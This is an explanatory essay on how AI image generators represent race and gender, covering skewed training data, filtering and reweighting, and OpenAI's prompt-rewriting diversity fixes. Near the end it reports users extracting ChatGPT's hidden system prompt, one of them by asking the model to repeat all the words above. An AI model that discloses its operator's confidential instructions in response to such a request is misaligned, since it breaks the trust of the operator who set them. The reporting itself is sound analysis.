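# Overcorrection in how AI image generators represent race and gender

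## How an image generator fills in what a prompt leaves out

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a doctor", it can correctly show a woman or a man of any race. The prompt "the Founding Fathers" allows far less variation, because it refers to the leaders of the American Revolution, who were particular men and all white. Neither prompt mentions race. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the image generator in ChatGPT, describes tests with both prompts. More variety across repeated attempts counts as better for "a doctor", while the right amount for "The founding fathers" is none.

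A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open a trait that the picture has to show. The system's default is what it tends to show in that case. Defaults have often left out women and people of color, and companies have tried to correct them since 2022. Some corrections went too far the other way. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini depicted soldiers of Nazi Germany as racially diverse, which critics called overcorrection. Neither of the two prompts above mentions race. It takes knowledge of history to tell that the doctor could be of any race but the Founding Fathers were white, so a rule that varies race whenever a prompt doesn't mention it will treat both prompts the same.

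### From the user's words to the picture

ChatGPT and similar products process a user's request in several steps before generating an image. First, a chat model, the language model that holds the conversation, reads the request along with a system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. For DALL·E 3, the image model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, it contained the company's rules on safety, fairness and copyright, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*.

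The chat model then writes a new prompt, and the image model receives that text instead of the user's, a step called prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and added specific detail to vague requests, including detail about the people in the scene, which OpenAI called "grounding". The practice continued after DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a 2026 guide for developers, gives a sample request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter, which the original wording left slightly open, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. Google's rewriter is on by default for several versions of its Imagen model, but developers can turn it off, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Developers could not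 turn off rewriting for DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes more checks around the image model. The system can refuse a request before generation, and a monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, followed by the finished image. These checks look for policy violations such as sexual content, gore and extremism. None of the listed categories covers whether the people in a picture fit the request, so a wrongly drawn Founding Father would presumably pass. The "thinking mode" that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 has a better chance of catching that mistake. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system can reason about a basic prompt and search the web before it draws.

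System prompts, prompt rewriting and filters are all post-hoc controls, meaning that a company adds them around a model after its main training. They make image generators hard to study, because many components contribute to a picture and it is hard to tell which one caused a given result. For this reason, *Stable Bias*, a 2023 paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, uses the word "systems" for text-to-image products instead of "models". An outsider who receives a picture of a female doctor cannot know whether the image model tends to draw women or the rewriting step inserted the word "woman", unless the company also returns the rewritten prompt, as OpenAI does for developers.

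### Why the model has to choose

DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, work by diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. If z₀ is a compressed version of the clean picture, the noisy version at step t is

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

where ε is random noise and the two coefficients set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains. To make a new picture, the system starts from noise alone and removes a little at a time, with the prompt steering each estimate. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The output is therefore one draw from p(image | prompt), the distribution of pictures that the model has learned to associate with that text. If most of the training pictures that go with "doctor" show men, most draws will probably show men too.

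A photograph of a face cannot leave gender or skin tone blank. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, trace the problem to the fact that texts and pictures leave out different things. In English, a writer can mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, but a picture of the boss will usually suggest one. When the prompt doesn't specify a detail, they argue, the model is likely to rely on correlations in its training data. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a test of three early generators, says the model must "fill in the blanks". The same thing happens with objects. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white.

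Details that a prompt leaves out seem to take shape at different times during generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Half of their 6,000 test questions concerned things the prompt had mentioned, and half concerned things it had not, such as the color of a letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". Accuracy stayed roughly level across the steps for the mentioned things but tended to rise for the unmentioned ones. Among the latter, layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while clothing, hair and color became much clearer later. A low early score is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because the language model may miss information that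 is present.

Some newer products use native image generation, in which the model that reads the conversation also makes the picture. OpenAI's 2025 version is autoregressive, meaning it builds its output in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it. *Introducing 4o image generation* says OpenAI trained it on the "joint distribution of online images and text". The model doesn't use the noise-removal procedure, but it still has to fill in the doctor's appearance from learned associations.

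Rewriting adds a second draw in front of the first. The chance of a given picture becomes a sum over all the rewritten prompts that the chat model might produce:

p(image | request) = Σ p(rewrite | request) × p(image | rewrite)

Microsoft notes that the rewriting step is itself random, so one request can lead to many different images. A varied set of doctors can therefore come from the rewriter or from the image model. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that the variety of a model's images falls markedly as prompts grow more complex, even though the images still match the text. So as the rewriter adds more text, its additions probably do more to determine who appears.

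Hutchinson and colleagues consider whether a generator could avoid choosing details that the prompt leaves out, an approach they call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". Given the prompt "a boss", it could draw a stick figure, blur whatever the prompt did not mention, or show the boss from behind. This works for some pictures but is useless to someone who wants a portrait. Their alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of images that together cover the possible readings, so that "a boss" yields many different people. They think this is more practical, but it leaves open which possibilities belong in the set.

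### Erasure and distortion

An image generator can erase a group, by showing it rarely or never where it could well appear, or distort it, by showing it in a way that contradicts the facts or the request, or that relies on a stereotype. DALL·E 3 did both, so pushing a system away from one error may not be enough to fix it. OpenAI found in early testing that the people in its images tended to be white, young and female, and tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe a wider range of people. Early versions then added details that changed the request, which the company calls over-grounding. In one example, a rewritten prompt for a palace of tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to the description of an old man in a park changed the scenery behind him as well as his face.

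The white default persisted in other requests. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had the chatbot write short scenes about people in four occupations, with no demographic details, and then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men. Women appeared in the background of 17 pastor images and 12 judge images, so checking only whether an image included a woman would have missed the pattern. Ferreira suspects that the long prompts got around OpenAI's measures for variety. The sample is small and Ferreira alone classified the images, but such a uniform result is unlikely to be due to chance.

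### Balanced compared with what?

A set of images can only be called skewed relative to a reference distribution, the mix of people that the images ought to match. If 90 percent of a country's nurses were women (an invented figure), images of "a nurse" that matched this workforce would show about 90 women in 100 pictures. Images that matched the population of the country or the world would show about 50. Equal shares for women and men would also give 50, but for race, equal shares and population shares differ. Over the seven racial categories in OpenAI's 2025 tests, equal shares would give each group about 14 pictures in 100, whatever its share of nurses or of the population. If a system showed 70 women, that would be too few for the workforce target and too many for the others, so people could accuse it of bias in either direction and be right by their own target.

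Researchers often compare generated images with the national workforce. Luccioni and colleagues took 146 occupations from US labor statistics, in which women made up 47 percent of workers on average. When a captioning program described DALL·E 2's pictures of those occupations, only 20 percent of the captions that mentioned a gender mentioned a woman. Luccioni and colleagues also note that generated figures have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so every such count depends on who or what interprets their features. The choice of benchmark matters even when the skew is obvious. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* reports that the news organization Bloomberg found women in 7 percent of one tool's images of doctors, while 39 percent of actual US doctors are women. Raising the tool's figure to 39 percent would match the profession but still fall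 11 points short of an even split.

Ferreira argues that there is no correct mix for generic scenes. Technology conferences in Silicon Valley and Nairobi draw different crowds, and a prompt that names neither place doesn't settle which is meant. That seems right about exact proportions, but it doesn't justify extremes, since a run of 20 white male judges is a poor match for nearly any reference distribution. OpenAI also says there is no single "correct" balance, and in 2023 it acknowledged that its chosen mix might not match any particular culture or region. By 2025 it had stated an eventual goal of setting defaults to suit the user's location. That would require choosing a local reference distribution, which for nurses in the imaginary country could mean showing mostly women.

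### Variety across prompts and within one

A set of images can be balanced by gender overall and still follow a stereotype within each prompt. Suppose a system answers ten requests for "an engineer" with ten men and ten requests for "a nurse" with ten women. Women make up half of the twenty people but none of the engineers. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, quantifies this difference. For two genders, it ranges from 0, when every picture shows the same gender, to 1, when the split is even. Here it is 1 for the whole set and 0 within each prompt, so all the variety comes from changing the prompt. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) proposes a measure that separates the variety due to prompts from the variety a model adds by itself.

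In OpenAI's 2025 tests of prompts for a single person, 21 percent of the people its new image generator produced were women, up from 14 percent for DALL·E 3. When the company ran each prompt 20 times, 46 percent of prompts produced more than one gender, up from 35 percent. If every prompt had carried the same 21 percent chance of producing a woman, about 99 percent would have produced both genders (1 − 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.99), so women must have been concentrated in some prompts and almost absent from others. Two thirds of the people were white, but race varied within more prompts than gender did, with 85 percent producing more than one race.

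The overall mix of people also depends on which prompts are counted. The people DALL·E 3 generated were more often female in the 2023 trial, where users chose the prompts, but 86 percent male on OpenAI's 2025 list of test prompts. Users also don't always want more variety among the images from one prompt. In its instructions for generating training data, *T-DIG* (2026) describes it as a problem that four to eight images from one prompt can look very similar, but adds that useful variety depends on the person and their goals.

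A company that wants its image generator to show more women as doctors can write a diversity instruction, a rule to vary the race, gender or other traits of the people in its images. It then needs a scope condition, which defines when the rule applies, to exclude images of the Founding Fathers. Companies have been writing and revising such rules since 2022, but both erasure and distortion have kept recurring. The question is why, and what we can learn from this about specifying a model's behavior with broad rules added after training.

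## Skewed defaults and the filtering of training data

Companies began correcting image generators because the early ones had heavily skewed defaults. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion by requesting "a photo of the face of" people in ten occupations, with 100 images for each. By its measure, 99 percent of the software developers in the images were white, compared with 56 percent of those in the United States. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant in the images was a woman.

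To classify the faces, Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. They averaged the numbers for photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, then assigned each generated face to the closest average. A face only slightly closer to the white average than to the others still counted as white, so the 99 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The generated images also reversed one real difference in the workforce rather than exaggerating it. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that the model links whiteness with prestige.

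Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, then used software to sort the images into 24 groups of similar pictures. They matched each image of an occupation to the group it resembled most, which avoided assigning a race or gender to individual faces. The table divides their 146 occupations into fifths by women's share of each occupation's US workforce. The figures for the generators are the percentage of occupation images that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

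| Occupations | US workers, % women | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but showed too few women in the occupations between them. DALL·E 2 showed too few women across the whole range. It also did worst on race. In the occupations with the most Black workers, Black people held 22 percent of the jobs, but only 4.5 percent of DALL·E 2's images fell into groups associated with Black people. Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI was changing their prompts before the model received them, so the DALL·E 2 figures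 describe the whole product rather than the model alone. *Social Biases Text To Image Generation* (2023) reports similar extremes, with almost no women among DALL·E 2's CEOs and computer programmers and almost no men among Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers.

All three audits compared their results with the US workforce. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that such a comparison can't show whether a model amplified the skew in its training data or just copied it. Distinguishing the two requires examining the training data.

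### Who appears in web images

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from LAION, a family of public datasets that pair web images with their alt text, the description in a page's code that a screen reader can read aloud. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and classify about 200 million people in one of these datasets. Men made up 42 percent and women 35 percent, and the rest were unclear or mixed. The software could not assign a race in more than half of cases, but it labeled about 28 percent of the people as white, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. These labels describe only appearance. When two people checked a sample, they disagreed with each other about race almost as often as they disagreed with the software.

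A ratio of 42 to 35 is far milder than the skew in the generated pictures. For a prompt such as "a nurse", though, the relevant training pictures are those whose text contains that word. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for roles and traits and compared the share of women in the matching training pictures with the share in Stable Diffusion's output. A linear fit explained about 64 percent of the variation between words, so words that went with more women in the data usually produced more women. But the fit would be equally good if the model had shifted the results for every word toward men, so it doesn't settle whether the model amplifies the skew in its training data. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the pictures showed people who weren't white.

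The data also link groups to particular subjects. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. Consistent with this, when Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a terrorist", it produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. Asking for "a white terrorist" still produced many of the same long beards, and most images of "a white poor person" showed people with dark skin, some with blue eyes. The model reproduced the stereotype even when the prompt specified otherwise, which is distortion as well as skew.

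Some of the imbalance comes from how people filter these datasets. LAION's creators kept a picture only if CLIP rated its text as a close enough match, and they discarded most of what they had collected. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter of this kind that keeps the top 30 percent of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The filter was meant only to remove badly matched text, but it was more likely to drop material about LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered collection, and Hong and colleagues call their further loss "exclusion amplification".

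### What captions leave unsaid

People often mention a trait only when it seems unusual. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that LAION's captions for pictures of mechanics stated the person's gender 68 percent of the time when the picture showed a woman, but only 30 percent of the time when it showed a man. A user who types just "a mechanic" is therefore writing a caption like those that usually went with pictures of men.

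CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts, treats race in a similar way. In the tests in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), CLIP scored "a photo of a person" as a better match than "a photo of a white person" for 33 to 54 percent of white faces, depending on the dataset. For Black and Asian faces, the text that named the race tended to score higher. Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" looked most like light-skinned Western men, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which also measures the defaults of two newer generators.

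These habits explain much of what looks like amplification. Seshadri and colleagues defined it as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the data. In their example, women were 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent of those that Stable Diffusion generated, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. But the training pictures consisted of two kinds. Women were 40 percent of the engineers where the caption stated a gender and 10 percent where it didn't. The test prompts stated no gender, and against the matching captions A is zero.

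Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, with four prompts each and 500 images per prompt. Average amplification was 12.6 points when measured against all training captions that named the occupation. It fell to 8.7 when they dropped captions that stated a gender, and to 4.4 when they also picked the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.7. That figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified a man or a woman. For captions that didn't, it was 2.1.

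Most of the skew in Stable Diffusion's output therefore came from its training data, and a smaller part is still unexplained. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) also found no consistent amplification. The gender skew for coaches was about the same in the output as in the data, and for designers it was smaller. A user who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten sees a skewed result either way, but the cause affects the remedy. Adding pictures of female engineers to the training data may do little for that user if every new caption says "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type.

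Training data don't determine the output completely, either. Most diffusion systems use a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the removal of noise. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = s(prompt) + w × [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)]

A larger w usually makes images fit the prompt better and vary less. Roos and colleagues suspected that it also pushes images toward the typical member of a category, which for "surgeon" may be a man. In experiments with Stable Diffusion and several smaller models, they found that adjusting such settings could raise or lower the skew without changing the trained model.

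### How a safety filter removed women

In a June 2022 post about DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI described how one of its safety measures had made a skew worse. To keep the model from producing graphic violence or sexual content, the company trained classifiers to recognize such pictures and removed them from the data. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all of them, reasoning that training the model on more data later would be easier than making it forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

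To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. Because the two models differed only in their data, this is much better evidence that filtering increased the skew than an audit of a finished product can give.

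OpenAI suggested two reasons. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been more likely to flag a harmless picture if it showed a woman. The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50 percent of the mentions to about 48 percent. That drop is small compared with the near disappearance of female CEOs, so the filter probably removed some kinds of picture at a much higher rate than average, or the model exaggerated the loss.

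### Reweighting the data that remained

OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights, rather than restoring the removed ones, so that training on the filtered dataset would have roughly the same effect as training on the full one. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) had earlier presented a similar method for other image models.

OpenAI first drew pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets in equal numbers and trained a new classifier to guess which dataset each picture x came from. It then turned the classifier's answer into a weight:

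w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. In training, the system multiplies the model's error on each surviving picture by the picture's weight, so a weight of 4 has about the same effect as including the picture four times.

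Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of CEOs, 400 of women and 600 of men (invented figures), and a filter wrongly removes 200 of the women. Women fall from 40 percent of the pictures to 25 percent. For a picture of a woman, the classifier's best estimate is

P(unfiltered | woman) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.615

which gives a weight of 0.615 / 0.385 ≈ 1.6. The same calculation for a man gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The 200 women now count as 320 pictures and the 600 men as 480, so women are back at 40 percent.

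This method does not require anyone to label the pictures of women, because the classifier learns which kinds of picture the filter has made rarer. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. Every picture left in the filtered dataset has passed that rule, so a classifier that had learned it would give them all the same weight (0.8 in this example), and women would stay at 25 percent. A simpler classifier detects only that pictures of women have become rarer, which is the information needed to correct the imbalance.

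OpenAI trained its filtered model further on the weighted data, and the model's images came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a problem. In the weighted captions, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1 percent each. These word counts are weaker evidence than the images because they don't measure what the model draws.

Even when it works perfectly, this repair only undoes the filter's effect. In the example, it brings women back to 40 percent rather than 50 because its target is the unfiltered data. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and described bias in the original dataset as a difficult problem that it was still studying. Choi and colleagues had used a different target, a separate, smaller collection assembled to be more representative. The same calculation can shift a model's output toward any such collection. To do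 this for CEOs, a company would first have to decide what mix of people the collection should contain.

Reweighting also can't restore pictures that the filter removed. If the filter had left only five of the 400 women, each would have to count 80 times as much as a man, and the model would mostly learn what those five looked like. If it had left none, no weight would help. Reweighting also doesn't change a picture's content or caption, so a picture of a woman captioned "female CEO" may still have little effect on what the model produces for the prompt "a ceo".

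For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. The company said this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, because women were overrepresented in the sexual images that the filters caught. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the model's tendency, in its early trial, to show people as young, white and female by default.

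A looser filter presumably leaves more for later controls to catch. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive images, most noticeably of women, from harmless prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the finished image. If it finds a problem, the system generates the image again while steering away from whatever triggered the classifier. The rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7 percent on a set of prompts designed to provoke them.

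## Adding demographic words to prompts, from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

Reweighting the training data could at best return DALL·E 2 to the skew of its unfiltered pictures. On July 18, 2022, within weeks of describing that method, OpenAI announced another technique to make DALL·E's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level", meaning in the software around the image model, when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI gave "firefighter" as an example of such a prompt.

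The change therefore applied whenever a prompt for a person didn't specify race or gender. That would include a prompt for a medieval pope, which specifies no race, and the announcement mentioned no exceptions for historical period or place. The target was a single mix of people for the whole world, so it would have been the same for firefighters in Oslo and in Lagos.

As evidence that the technique worked, OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It did not report how many users there were or what share of them said so before or after. If the figure compares shares of users, it could describe a rise from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 8 percent to 96 percent. The starting share could have been at most about 8 percent, because 12 times any larger share would exceed 100 percent.

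More seriously, the measure could detect too little diversity but not overcorrection. A racially mixed group of Founding Fathers would have counted as a success, and so would a set of firefighters with no white people. OpenAI published no figures for how often the images still fit the request or how closely their demographics matched those of the world's population.

### Evidence from unfinished signs

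OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but users had a good idea by the end of the day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes an experiment by Andy Baio, a Twitter user who gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words for gender or race to some prompts. If the software turned the request into "a sign that spells woman", the image model would paint the extra word on the sign.

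Other users got similar results, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. One asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign, a subject that has little to do with race or gender. The model could instead have learned words like "women" and "Black" from photographs of protest signs, which often contain them. Running the same prompt before July 18 would have tested this. But the timing and OpenAI's phrase "at the system level" favor Baio's explanation.

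Adding words is attractive because it changes the mix of people without retraining the model. It also leaves the model's own default in place for every prompt that receives no extra word. Suppose DALL·E 2 drew women in 5 percent of its pictures of a CEO and 98 percent of its pictures of a nurse. The software adds "woman" to 30 percent of prompts and "man" to another 30 percent, and the model obeys the added word 95 percent of the time (all of these figures are invented). The share of women is then

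CEOs: 0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 percent

Nurses: 0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 98 ≈ 69 percent

Both shares are much closer to even than before, but most of the CEOs pictured are still men and most of the nurses are still women. To remove the skew completely, the software would have to add a demographic word to every prompt, including more prompts where the word makes the image worse.

The Daily Beast reported that DALL·E 2's images of a CEO, which had shown almost only white men, showed a wider range of people after the change. Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the outlet that the fix was a "band-aid" because the model was still biased, but "better than nothing" because the images are what people see. Offert and Phan are harsher. They argue that OpenAI had corrected the user instead of the model, and that the fix concealed the model's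 whiteness while helping a commercial launch. Both views hold that the fix left the model's bias in place, and the practical difference between them depends on how often that bias still shows in the images.

In a later test for *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik (2023) asked DALL·E 2 for "a portrait of a person". The new technique should have covered this prompt, since *A Friendly Face* gives "a portrait of a teacher" as an example of the kind it applied to. Of 50 images, 70 percent showed men and at least 70 percent showed white people. None showed anyone who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. China alone has more than a sixth of the world's population, so a generator that matched the world's population would produce a set of 50 images with no East Asian faces only about once in 9,000 tries. However, Naik used OpenAI's interface for developers,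 where the technique may not have applied, so the correction could have been either too weak or absent.

### What the extra words did to the pictures

Naik also added words for gender, race or age to prompts for dozens of occupations, generated 250 images for each, and used software to classify the people shown. In most cases the images matched the added word. But about 5 percent of DALL·E 2's pictures of a "male childcare worker" showed women, and at least 9 percent of its pictures of a "black mail carrier" showed white people. Such mismatches were more common with Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 24 percent of its pictures of "a female police officer" and women in 60 percent of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant". The software surely misclassified some faces, though probably not enough to explain a figure like 60 percent.

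Even when an added word had its intended effect, it could also change other things in the picture. DALL·E 2's pictures of "an announcer" mostly showed men. Adding "female" to the prompt produced women, but they were mostly East Asian. The pictures of a "male announcer" showed a better racial mix.

Naik measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Software converts every picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and then calculates

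FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary within each set. A lower score means a closer match. The second part of the formula compares the spread of the two sets, so a generator that makes nearly the same good picture 250 times will still score badly.

The pictures of "an announcer" scored 201. Adding "female" worsened the score to 237, and adding "male" improved it to 164. Naik suspects that the lack of variety among the women explains much of the difference. Part of the gap could also reflect what the image searches for real pictures returned, since these were run separately for each gender. Pictures of male CEOs, roofers and bus drivers also scored better than pictures of women in those jobs, but for nurses and childcare workers, pictures of women scored better.

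This is a problem for any correction that works by adding words, because it is meant to request combinations the model rarely produces by itself, such as a female roofer, and the model tends to draw those worst. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, a summary of the same research, describes adding words as mostly effective but often harmful to variety and quality. A company that judged its correction only by counting women and people of color would miss any such loss.

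### GPT-4 takes over the rewriting

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4, the language model that then ran ChatGPT, add demographic words when it rewrote users' prompts. Software that attaches "Asian" or "woman" to the end of a prompt ignores the rest of it. GPT-4 could identify a prompt as being about the American Revolution and describe what the Founding Fathers looked like. OpenAI could therefore give it diversity instructions that depended on what the prompt meant.

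The default also changed between models, from favoring men in DALL·E 2 to favoring young white women in the early trial of DALL·E 3. Adding "woman" to prompts might have helped with DALL·E 2, but it would have made DALL·E 3's skew worse. Some of the change may have come from the prompts users chose, but it is still a reason to be careful about reusing one model's correction in the next.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* illustrates the tuning of ChatGPT's prompt rewriting with images of "a portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the change. OpenAI then tested whether ChatGPT added race and gender to the prompts that should receive them, and what mix of people it described when it did. This goes further than the 2022 measure because it evaluates whether the decision to add anything was right.

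The two humans in the potato kings' palace appeared because that decision went wrong. OpenAI reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Adding "Japanese" to the description of the old man in the park was reasonable in itself, so that example shows that even a justified addition can change parts of the picture unintentionally.

In another example from the system card, the prompt described a man playing the guitar and a woman playing the violin in a small concert venue, without naming the woman's race. When the prompt called the man Asian, the woman tended to look Asian too, but when it called him African, her appearance did not shift in the same way. This effect of one person's description on another's appearance may be why OpenAI later told ChatGPT to describe every person in a scene separately. Longer descriptions can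 also introduce stereotypes, as when a system in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) expanded "a cab driver" into a man with a "weathered face".

OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriting step. Three used ChatGPT's original system prompt, and three used one tuned for diversity. In some versions, a second language model then rewrote ChatGPT's text, either GPT-4 again or a specially trained version of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored each version on its combined accuracy across several tasks that represented the behavior OpenAI considered ideal.

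| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0. Tuning the system prompt had raised the score by 3.2 points, and a second rewrite by GPT-3.5 would have raised it by another 13.1. Even the untuned prompt scored higher than the released version when used with the second rewrite.

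OpenAI explained that it had weighed performance against complexity and latency, the time a user waits for a result. A second rewrite requires running another language model before the image model can start. That is a sensible concern for a consumer product, but OpenAI knowingly released a weaker correction than it had available. It is hard to say how much weaker, because OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only in relation to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean that ChatGPT handled 64 percent of prompts correctly. The combined score also doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. ChatGPT may have lost points for failing to vary white doctors or for adding people to a crowd of potatoes.

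### The instructions that users extracted

After DALL·E 3's release, users got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its system prompt. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, credits Dustin Miller with sharing an extracted copy and reports getting the same instructions independently. OpenAI did not officially confirm the text, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, which matters because language models can invent text.

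There are good reasons to think the leaked text was genuine, though. The Decoder found that ChatGPT returned the same text for different accounts, while an invented answer would probably vary. Willison knew of no leaked system prompt that had turned out to be wrong, and says language models are very good at repeating text they have just read. The text also matches what ChatGPT did. In October 2023, users could click on an image to see the prompt ChatGPT had written for it, which made the rewriting far easier to study than the words DALL·E 2 added without showing users.

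The wording had changed by late November. Kotrotsos (2023) published a copy of the system prompt dated November 27 in *Dalle System prompt 27-11*. In early 2024, Conitzer and Leben reported for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI that Leben had extracted a matching rule in December by asking the model to repeat all the words above. The table compares the main points.

| | October 2023 | November and December 2023 |
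|---|---|---|
| Images per request | Four by default | One |
| Race and gender | State both for each person | State both for each person |
| Mix within an occupation | Not all the same race or gender | Not all the same race or gender |
| Mix of races overall | No stated proportions | "EQUAL probability" for all descents |
| The words "various" and "diverse" | Only for groups of more than three | Never |
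| Number of people | Keep the number requested | No such instruction |
| Fictional characters | Leave their origins alone | Leave their origins alone |

The change from four images to one makes the rule harder to follow. In October, ChatGPT wrote four descriptions together, so it could make one doctor Black and another South Asian. With a single image, any variety has to come from differences between conversations, and ChatGPT has no access to the images it has generated for other people. OpenAI may have added the clause about equal probability for this reason.

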